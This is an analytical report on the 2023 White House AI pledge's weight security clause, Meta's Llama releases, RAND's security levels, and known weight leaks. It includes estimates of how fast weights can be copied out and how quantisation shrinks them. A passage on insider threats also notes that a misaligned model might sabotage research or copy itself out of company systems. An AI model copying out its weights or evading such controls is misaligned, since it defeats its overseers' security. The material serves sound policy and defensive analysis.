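# The 2023 White House Pledge to Protect AI Model Weights, and Companies Such as Meta That Publish Theirs

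## Model weights, Llama 2 and the signing of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety and security of their models. In the third (the "weight security clause"), they promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from hackers and from insiders, meaning employees or partners with legitimate access. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was one of the seven. Three days earlier, it had released the weights of its newest language model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. This report examines how the promise relates to that release, and whether the promise has ever affected a company's decision to publish a model.

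### What weights are, and what it means to hold them

A language model is a very long calculation. Software turns a user's text into numbers and combines them with a large, fixed set of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each word or fragment of a word (a "token") that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over an enormous quantity of example text, until the predictions are good, so the weights hold whatever the model has learned. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes, in a report on open models required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, that the values of the weights determine how the model behaves.

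Besides its weights, a working model chiefly needs an architecture (the plan of which numbers to combine, and in what order) and the code that carries out the plan. These are short and often already public. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's technical paper on the model, describes a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models of the time, with a handful of changes taken from published research. The money goes into producing the weights. Training the largest Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens of text took 1,720,320 hours of processing on Nvidia A100 chips, which would have taken a single chip about 196 years. The result was 70 billion numbers. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up roughly 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

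Anyone who copies that drive has the model without spending the 196 years of GPU time it took to train. They still need expensive hardware to run the largest version at a useful speed, but they need nothing else from Meta. This is presumably why the White House called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" in its press summary of the promises (the "fact sheet").

Most leading developers in 2023 kept their models' weights private. People use these closed models through a web page or a programming interface (an API), and the company runs them on its own machines. It can log requests, filter answers, ban a customer or switch the model off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence with some limits.

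A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of that control. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on data they choose, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it the hospital's own terminology. Someone else might remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, then share the altered copy. Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed, since users find wordings that get around the refusals and some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but NTIA judges that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware. This suits a clinic or bank that does not want to send its data to a technology company, but it also means that the developer cannot see how people use the model.

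The developer also cannot take the weights back. It can ask a hosting site to delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other routes. Some developers use such routes from the start. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central point where anyone could stop the copying.

A developer can also share weights without fully publishing them, by giving them only to researchers it has vetted or by releasing a model in stages and watching for trouble before widening access. Meta tried something like the first approach with its original LLaMA model, which it gave to researchers on request. The weights leaked online in March 2023. By July Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access, and it dropped the vetting for Llama 2.

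### Llama 2, Tuesday 18 July 2023

Meta announced Llama 2 jointly with Microsoft, its "preferred partner" for the model. The model was free for research and commercial use, and the download included the weights (Meta, 2023). Microsoft offered it through its Azure cloud service from the first day. It was also available through Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

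Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each size had a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, trained further to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Meta had also trained a model with 34 billion weights but did not release it that day. Touvron and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had lacked the time to "sufficiently red team" it, meaning to attack it on purpose to find out what harm it could do. Meta therefore held back one set of weights that week for a safety reason, but it had decided to do so before it signed the White House pledge.

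On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9 per cent, against 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It trailed both by a wide margin on programming. To test safety, Meta had human raters judge how its chat models and several rivals answered about 2,000 hostile prompts. Llama 2-Chat did well, though the researchers warned that the rating standards probably favoured it. All the testing was in English, and the researchers told developers to run their own safety tests before building on the model.

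Meta defended publishing its models partly on safety grounds. It argued that thousands of outside developers stress-testing a model would find its problems faster than one company would, and that Meta could then fix them in later versions. This argument is familiar from software and has some merit, but it applies less well to weights than to, say, a web browser. A browser can update itself, but releasing a corrected Llama does not change the copies of the flawed version that people already have, which they can keep using if they prefer.

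Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gives anyone who clicks to accept it a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model. Users must pass the licence on with any copy, and must not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. This clause does not apply to companies that passed the limit later. Fortune (2023) interpreted the clause as a way to lock out rivals, which seems right, as few companies besides Meta's direct competitors have that many users.

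The licence also binds users to Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits uses including terrorism, child exploitation, spam, malware, unlicensed legal or medical practice, military use, weapons development, and the operation of critical infrastructure. Users must also tell their own customers about any known dangers of what they build. Meta provides an address for reporting violations and can end the licence of anyone who breaks the rules, who must then delete the model. But Meta has no technical means of enforcing these rules once it has released the files. It would have to sue to force someone to delete the model, and it cannot see violations that nobody reports.

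Meta called the release "open source", and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in the announcement that "open source drives innovation". In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of the term for software, asked Meta to stop describing it that way. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The 700-million-user clause breaks the first rule, and the use policy breaks the second. OSI objects to use restrictions because nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, and it gave the example of the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices and rockets. It noted that Meta's list of prohibited uses rules out work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which could be highly beneficial. A year later,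 OSI made the same complaint about the Llama 3 models in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

Llama 2 also differs from open-source software in what Meta released. Open-source software comes with its source code, which a programmer needs to change the program or rebuild it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would arguably include the training data, but the licence lists only weights and several kinds of code as parts of Llama 2. A downloader can alter the model but could not retrace how Meta made it. This report therefore uses the more exact term "open-weight" from here on.

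### The signing, Friday 21 July 2023

A White House official briefed reporters on the new commitments that Thursday and said that in some cases they would change what companies were already doing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came to Washington the next day. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* named the executives expected at the meeting, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, attended for the company. He said Meta was "pleased to make these voluntary commitments" and called them an important first step.

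The full text of the pledge is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to red-team their models with inside and outside experts, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect proprietary and unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who find and report flaws. They also promised to give users a way to recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market. To protect weights, the companies agreed to limit access, run a programme for detecting insider threats and store the weights securely.

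The commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke one faced no penalty. The White House presented them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of compliance so far, identifies the main design flaw as the lack of any White House mechanism to monitor what the companies did or report it to the public.

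Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments, so they remain in place on paper.

The White House's method has not changed much either. On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Zuckerberg, signed a new accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that its steps are also voluntary but could be put into law later.

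Promising to protect model weights cannot have been hard for most of the seven companies that signed in July 2023. They mainly sold access to closed models, and anyone who stole the weights would have had the product. Meta's position was odder because it had just given its newest weights to anyone who would accept a licence, and two of its fellow signatories, Microsoft and Amazon, were helping to distribute them. Meta's licence still described Llama 2 as "proprietary", the same word used in the clause it then signed.

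In the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, found no explanation of how a company should make that decision. Meta had certainly intended to publish Llama 2. It then promised to keep weights safe, along with companies that would never have published their best models, and it is not obvious which weights Meta had in mind.

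## What the weight security clause requires

The weight security clause sets out four duties in 87 words. Companies must treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights somewhere secure. The duties cover only models "in scope", which in July 2023 meant models more powerful than any on the market.

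The clause contains no security standard and no provision for an audit. It also sets no deadline, although the White House text says the companies are making the commitments "immediately". WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, a law firm's commentary on the announcement, calls the commitments "often broadly worded". Judging whether a company has kept such a promise requires a more precise scale, and the most widely used one appeared in 2024.

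### Five kinds of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, published that scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real targets. The researchers sorted attackers by their resources into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), and had the experts estimate how feasible each method was for each category.

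They used these estimates to draw up five lists of defences, the security levels SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the attackers in the matching category and includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | A log of who opens the weights; a second login step besides a password |
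| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside experts who test the defences |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme; a cap on how many people have access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how much data can leave; a security team of about 100 |
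| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers of defence |

RAND offers the levels as a rough guide and warns against using them as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The upper half of the scale therefore rests on informed guesses, though it is still far more specific than anything in the clause.

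The clause mentions "cybersecurity and insider threat risks" but does not identify the outside attackers. WilmerHale assumed that they might be rival companies or nation-states. RAND's scale puts industrial espionage in OC3 and the operations of capable states in OC4 or OC5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these state operations as comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. A company could reasonably claim to have dealt with industrial spies without having done much about states.

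### Core intellectual property

The first duty is to treat weights as "core intellectual property for their business". In practice, a company would mark the weights as secret, control where staff may keep them and take legal action against anyone who steals them. Under American law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that was careless with its weights could also lose some of its legal protection.

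This duty has no fixed standard and depends on how well a company already guards its other secrets. Several of the signatories have large and experienced security teams, but RAND lists Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The Operation Aurora attack compromised trade secrets at Google more than a decade before the pledge, and hackers stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. In 2023 both companies promised to guard their weights as carefully as they guard this kind of information.

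A commercial standard may also be the wrong one. A company that loses its weights to a competitor bears the loss itself, but if a criminal group removes the model's safeguards and uses it for fraud or hacking, other people bear most of the harm. RAND similarly distinguishes the commercial motive for protecting a model from the public's interest in its security. A firm that spends only as much on protection as the weights are worth to its own business will probably spend too little.

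The clause also covers only weights, so a company could comply fully and still lose the methods it used to train the model. That know-how can be just as valuable to a competitor, and it is harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal it and notes that some ideas can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen.

### Limiting access

The second duty is to limit access to people "whose job function requires it". This is an ordinary security practice known as least privilege. RAND includes it at SL1, where it can mean little more than giving engineers different permissions from the human resources department. Under that reading, almost any technology company already complied.

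A strict reading would be much harder to satisfy, because few jobs require the weights themselves. Chatbot users only send and receive text. A researcher who fine-tunes a model needs to feed in data and get back the results of certain calculations. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore puts an interface between staff and the weights, so that people can do this work without being able to read the file. However, popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internal workings need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to replace these tools or use them only on an isolated machine.

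RAND also suggests that at SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data they can take out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights are not secure unless a company limits access to the low tens of people, while others considered such a strict limit unnecessary or unworkable.

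The clause doesn't limit how many people can have access to the weights, and it lets each company decide who qualifies. It also doesn't specify whether "those whose job function requires it" must work for the company. Cloud providers, contractors and research partners may need a model's weights for their work. Meta had run into this problem a few months earlier, when it shared the original LLaMA with outside researchers.

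### Detecting insiders

The third duty, to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", is the most demanding part of the clause on RAND's scale. The SL2 benchmark leaves out insiders, though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. An insider programme first appears at SL3, so a company that took this duty seriously would need to be at roughly that level, at least in how it deals with its own staff.

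At that level, the company checks the background of every employee and screens anyone with access to the weights every six months. It trains staff to report suspicious behaviour and tells them that it will prosecute people who tamper with sensitive files. Reporting seems worth the effort, because a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, cited by RAND, found that in almost 40 per cent of cases people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. The company also has two people approve any change to sensitive code, so that one dishonest engineer cannot secretly add a way to take the weights out. It gives outside testers an employee's login to find out how much damage a dishonest employee could do.

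A private company can investigate its own staff only to a limited extent. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each successive tier. They call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government security clearance, but leave open whether it would be enough without the government's help.

The draft also counts AI models among the possible insiders, because a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company's systems. It does not yet include measures aimed specifically at this threat. The drafters of the 2023 clause probably had only human insiders in mind, although the promise on red-teaming, two paragraphs earlier, does mention models that could copy themselves.

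The company again sets the standard for its insider programme, which must be "consistent with" the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. The clause also calls for detection, which is a weak safeguard because the company cannot get stolen weights back. Detection helps only if it happens before the copying finishes.

### How long copying takes

The largest Llama 2 model takes up 140 gigabytes (1,120 gigabits). A connection that carries one gigabit per second, which some homes have, could move it in just under 19 minutes. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each they take up 810 gigabytes, which the same connection could move in an hour and 48 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but the connections inside a data centre are many times faster than one gigabit per second.

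A thief might not need the weights at full precision, because RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, or half a byte. At that size, the largest Llama 2 model is 35 gigabytes and takes less than five minutes to copy. A security team that reviewed its logs every morning would usually be too late to stop the theft.

RAND therefore suggests making the copying slow. One of its options for SL3 is a server that accepts any code and data from approved researchers but sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, copying out 140 gigabytes would take about 40 years. Researchers could still work, since a test score or a page of text takes up very little space.

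This defence depends on the size of the model. RAND had in mind models of a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more. It proposes, for instance, limiting access to perhaps 50 approved researchers, each of whom could take out one gigabyte a month. If all 50 worked together, they would need 20 months to remove a terabyte, but only about three weeks to remove the four-bit version of Llama 2 70B. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who took over their accounts would not need their cooperation. RAND accepts that limiting the flow of data may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

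### An appropriately secure environment

The fourth duty covers "storing and working with the weights", and protecting them in use is harder than protecting them in storage. A company can protect a stored file by encrypting it and keeping the key somewhere else. To run a model, however, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and someone who controls that computer may then be able to read them.

The usual answer is confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends partly on a separate processor, and chip makers' guarantees don't cover attackers with physical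 access to the hardware.

The clause requires an "appropriately" secure environment but does not specify the threat. SL3 might be enough against criminals, but a determined foreign intelligence service would require SL5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought would probably need help from the national security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in the field. If the clause required SL5, no company could have complied on the day it signed, so presumably nobody read it that way.

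Companies have since begun to answer the question in published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these, including Meta's. Anthropic's is unusually specific about attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its list for the ASL-3 security standard, which includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list does not include states that develop new methods for a particular target. The same review criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of how much it should spend on containment instead of a numerical target. Even so, the policy specifies which thieves Anthropic expects to stop, unlike the 2023 clause.

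The stated purpose of the secure environment is "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release", so a company that takes sensible precautions and still has its weights stolen has not necessarily broken its pledge. The duty does not cover a release that the company itself approves, because that release is not unsanctioned.

RAND later compared how governments enforce security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four things a working system needs: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. The clause provides a rough version of the security requirements and none of the other three.

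### Two leaks at Meta

About a week after Meta began sharing the original LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, reports that the leak allegedly came from one of Meta's research partners. RAND cites the leak as a known case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND also counts the leak of a Mistral model, which the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024, as arguably a second case.

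In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about LLaMA. They warned that people could use it for fraud, malware and harassment, and criticised Meta for distributing it with so few protections. They asked how the company had assessed the risks beforehand and what it was doing to limit the damage. Six weeks later, Meta published the weights of Llama 2.

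The LLaMA case bears most directly on the duty to limit access. The researchers arguably did need the weights for their work, so Meta might have passed the clause's test. But each of them received a complete copy on a machine Meta did not control, and Meta could not have used an insider programme to monitor what they did with it. The security of the weights then depended on the most careless recipient. RAND's SL3 benchmark would have ruled this out, since it does not allow even the company's own staff to simply read the file.

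Kahn wrote that if such a leak happened again, it "would clearly violate the pledge". That seems too strong. The clause requires a company to take precautions, and a leak suggests that they were poor but doesn't prove it. Someone would have to investigate what the company had done beforehand, and the commitments don't assign anyone to do so. The commitments would also have to cover the leaked model, and LLaMA was well behind GPT-4.

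A similar leak may have happened in July 2024. The day before Meta launched Llama 3.1 405B, anonymous forum users reported that a copy of the base model was already circulating as a download of roughly 800 gigabytes. This episode is much less well documented than the first. If the copy was genuine, it must have come from Meta or from another organisation that already had the weights, perhaps a partner preparing to host the model. The relevant duties would then be to keep weights in a secure environment and to limit access to them. The practical harm was small because Meta published the same weights a day later. An early leak would matter more if a company were still testing a model and might decide not to release it.

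### Where the companies stand

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found no documented theft of weights from a leading AI company as of December 2025. The LLaMA leak presumably does not count as theft, because the files leaked from people Meta had given them to. But the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and such intruders typically go unnoticed for years.

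Hackers have got into the signatories' other systems, and Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email. They also report that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Some improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have.

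*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of unreleased models, estimates that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3. The estimate is one commentator's judgement, based on public information rather than an inspection. Some companies have begun to adopt measures from the next level, SL4. Anthropic, for example, restricts which programs can run on its systems and limits how much data can leave them, although it enforces the data limit through its network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. If the estimate is right, the companies have reached about the level that the clause's insider duty implies.

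The essay argues that this is no longer enough because the models have become much better at hacking. It proposes starting by protecting the models that companies use only internally, some of which have no safeguards, against the routine operations of state agencies.

Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from a task force whose contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

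The most serious recent incident involved Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic opened a limited programme for the model in April 2026. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised people reportedly reached it the same day through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. They were able to use the model, but the essay does not report that they copied its weights. Much as with LLaMA, an outsider with legitimate access let in others who had none.

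The month before, a badly configured website system had also revealed information about Mythos Preview earlier than Anthropic planned. That same month, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic presumably guards its weights more closely than that code. But the clause requires a company to protect its weights as carefully as its most valuable intellectual property, which would normally include the source code of a leading product.

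## How the wording let Meta sign

The weight security clause applies to a model only if the model is in scope and the company has not released its weights. Llama 2 met neither condition on the day Meta signed, so none of the clause's four duties applied to it. Even if Meta had signed first and published Llama 2 three days later, the clause would not have covered it, because the model was too weak to be in scope.

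### Llama 2 against the two tests

The White House's July text applied its promises about particular models only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave five examples of models that a new one would have to surpass, none of them Meta's: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

By Meta's own account, Llama 2 was well behind the best of these. Touvron and colleagues reported a "large gap in performance" between Llama 2 and both GPT-4 and the large version of PaLM 2. On a set of school maths problems, Llama 2 got 56.8 per cent right, against 80.7 for PaLM 2 and 92.0 for GPT-4. On a programming test, it scored 29.9 against GPT-4's 67.0. It came close to PaLM 2 only on trivia questions. The rivals' scores came from OpenAI's and Google's reports, so the test conditions may have differed, but probably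 not by enough to explain gaps of this size. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single capability score, gives Llama 2 116.4, Claude 2 119.9 and the original GPT-4 125.6. The gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4 is somewhat larger than the one between OpenAI's later models o3 and GPT-5.

The scores were not strictly needed to exclude Llama 2. The White House explained the frontier as "any currently released models", and by 21 July Llama 2 was one of them. A model cannot be more powerful than itself, so no released model could be in scope. The seven companies' promises about particular models therefore covered only models they were still building. Lawyers noticed this at once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as forward-looking and limited to the next generation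 of models.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) treated GPT-4 as the threshold and added that the commitments seemed to leave out narrow systems, which lack GPT-4's breadth. This exclusion follows from the word "overall" in the commitments. A model that was excellent at finding software flaws but mediocre at everything else would presumably be out of scope, even if criminals wanted its weights.

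The weights must also be unreleased. The clause's heading refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", but the sentence that creates the duty covers only "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope". The narrower wording avoids a conflict over Llama 2, which Meta's licence described as proprietary even though anyone could download it. If the duty covered proprietary weights as a separate group, as the heading might suggest, Meta would have promised to protect the Llama 2 weights from theft while publishing them.

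"Unreleased" also refers to the weights, not the product. The White House counted GPT-4 and Claude 2 as released models, although OpenAI and Anthropic offered them only as a service. A closed model's weights therefore remain unreleased even when customers can use the model.

Meta did have unreleased Llama 2 weights that week, because it had held back the 34-billion-parameter version. But that model was not powerful enough for the clause to apply. It was weaker than the 70-billion-parameter version that Meta had just published, which Epoch AI scores at 106.4. The clause therefore did not require Meta to protect the one size of Llama 2 that it considered insufficiently tested.

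### A duty that the company can end

The clause covers only unreleased weights, so a company's duty to protect them ends when it publishes them. The company does not have to notify the White House, wait for a reply or give a reason. In principle, Meta could train a model far more powerful than GPT-4, guard its weights closely for a year, and then post them online without breaking this clause of the pledge.

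Trade secrets work the same way, since a soft-drink company that guards its recipe may still publish it. The clause's phrase "core intellectual property" reflects the same idea that owners decide what to do with their property. The clause makes sense as a rule against theft, because weights that are free to everyone can't be stolen. It makes less sense as a way to keep dangerous weights from people who would misuse them, since someone who downloads the weights gets the same file as a thief.

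The White House did not define "released", so it is unclear whether sharing weights with a limited group counts, as when Meta gave the original LLaMA to approved researchers. If it does, a company could end its duty by giving the weights to a few hundred outsiders. If it doesn't, the company must keep protecting weights that are also on machines it does not control. The clause also treats a leak as an "unsanctioned release", so on a very literal reading a theft would end the company's duty to protect the weights. That can't have been the intention, though protecting the weights would do little good by then.

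Each version of a model also has its own weights. If Meta trained Llama 2 further for one of its own products and kept the result private, the new weights would be unreleased, even though they were built largely on public ones. The clause would cover them only if the new version was in scope.

### The moving frontier

The word "current" in the scope rule causes most of the difficulty. It could mean current in July 2023, when the White House published the text, or current when someone applies the rule.

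There are good reasons to fix the threshold at July 2023. The White House listed models by name and referred to models "currently released" in a dated document, and commentators that week explained the threshold by naming that summer's models. But a frontier normally moves, and the companies promised to keep to the commitments until regulation replaced them, which could take years. A fixed threshold would eventually cover very ordinary models. Microsoft's Phi-4 (130.1, released in December 2024) and Google's Gemma 3 27B (129.7, March 2025) both score higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's scale, but they are small open-weight models that nobody would have placed at the frontier when they came out.

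The question has practical consequences for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published on 23 July 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares the model on sixteen tests with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, newer than any available when Meta signed. Llama scored higher on fourteen, tied on one and lost on one. Epoch AI gives the 405B model 128.1, two and a half points above the original GPT-4 and eight above Claude 2. If the frontier stayed where it was in July 2023, the model was very probably in scope, and Meta owed its weights the clause's full protection until it published them. The unconfirmed leak reported the day before publication would then fall inside that period.

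If the frontier moves as new models come out, Llama's 405B model had to beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in May and June 2024, to exceed it. Meta's researchers wrote that it was "close to matching the state-of-the-art", which suggests they did not think it beat them. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0. Llama scored below both, though it trailed GPT-4o by less than half a point.

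Meta's own test results are less clear-cut. Llama 405B beat GPT-4o on nine of sixteen tests. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the fifteen tests with scores for both, lost on six and tied on one. Llama was ahead of both by number of wins, but several of those wins were by a fraction of a point, and Claude led by more than eight points on a test of graduate-level science. The White House did not specify how to measure "overall" power or who should measure it, so Meta could have argued either that its model was more powerful overall or that it was not.

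The date of the comparison also matters. The clause protects weights before release, so a company needs to know whether a model is in scope while still developing it. Before GPT-4o appeared on 13 May 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's list was 127.7, for the April version of GPT-4 Turbo. If Meta had finished the 405B model by then, it would have been in scope by 0.4 points, but only until GPT-4o came out.

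A frontier that moves every day also leads to an absurd result for closed models. If OpenAI trains a model better than anything available, the weights are in scope during development. On launch day the model becomes one of the "currently released models", and it drops out of scope because it cannot be more powerful than itself. OpenAI's duty to protect the weights would lapse just as the model became a product worth stealing. The most sensible version of a moving frontier therefore compares a model once, with everything others have released by the time it is ready, and keeps the result. This rule is not in the text, but without something like it the clause would protect very little.

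### The September wording

When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed which models the pledge covered but kept the weight security clause the same. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies the promises to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". Each company now had to compare a new model with its own most advanced one instead of the industry's.

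The September wording suited the new signatories better. Few of them had a model close to GPT-4, so under the July wording most would have promised very little. Under the September wording, a company such as Stability AI, which published the weights of its image generators, promised to protect each new best model until its release.

The September text has a similar problem with "current". The July text compares a model with those that companies have released, but the September text compares it with those that the company has "produced". Once a company finishes its best model, it has produced it. If "current" means today, that model is then compared with itself and is out of scope. The rule works only if the comparison is with the company's previous best model, or with its best model on the day it signed.

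Wang and colleagues, who graded the signatories on their public disclosures, compared the two wordings and chose to grade each company's flagship model, partly because the September text refers to a company's most advanced model and partly because the July text names several flagships. They acknowledged that other models might also be in scope. This was a reasonable way to compare sixteen companies, but it is a looser test than either text sets, because both texts cover only models more powerful than existing flagships.

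The September wording probably does not apply to Meta. The White House published it for the second group of companies, and Meta continued to say it had signed the commitments in July. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much depended on one sentence. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to estimate whether four of Meta's models would have been in scope before publication or, for the 34-billion version, while Meta held it back. Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025.

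| Model | Score | In scope if the frontier stays at July 2023? | In scope if the frontier moves? | In scope under the September wording (against Meta's previous best)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 34B | 106.4 | No | No | No |
| Llama 2 70B | 116.4 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128.1 | Yes | Narrowly no | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The September rule would have covered three of the four models, and the July rule with a moving frontier would have covered none. Maverick was far ahead of the models of July 2023 but nine points behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the month before. With a moving frontier, a company could keep publishing models slightly behind the leaders indefinitely without falling under the July promise. Stability AI, the other signatory best known at the time for publishing weights, had accepted a stricter rule than Meta.

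Senator Mark Warner (2023), a Virginia Democrat, objected to this gap three days after the signing. He asked the White House to extend all the commitments to less capable models, arguing that their wide use could lead to the most frequent misuse. In August he made the same request to the companies. He told Zuckerberg that Meta did "not appear inclined" to apply the commitments to models that were below the threshold or that it had released as open source. This is weak evidence of what Meta in particular had decided, because Warner sent the same sentence to Anthropic, OpenAI and the other signatories with only the company's name changed. But it shows that a senator who followed the issue closely understood the pledge to leave out models like Llama 2.

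### The sentence that is only in the fact sheet

The fact sheet's sentence about releasing weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered" does not appear in the commitments themselves. Their closest wording is the aim of reducing "the risk of unsanctioned release".

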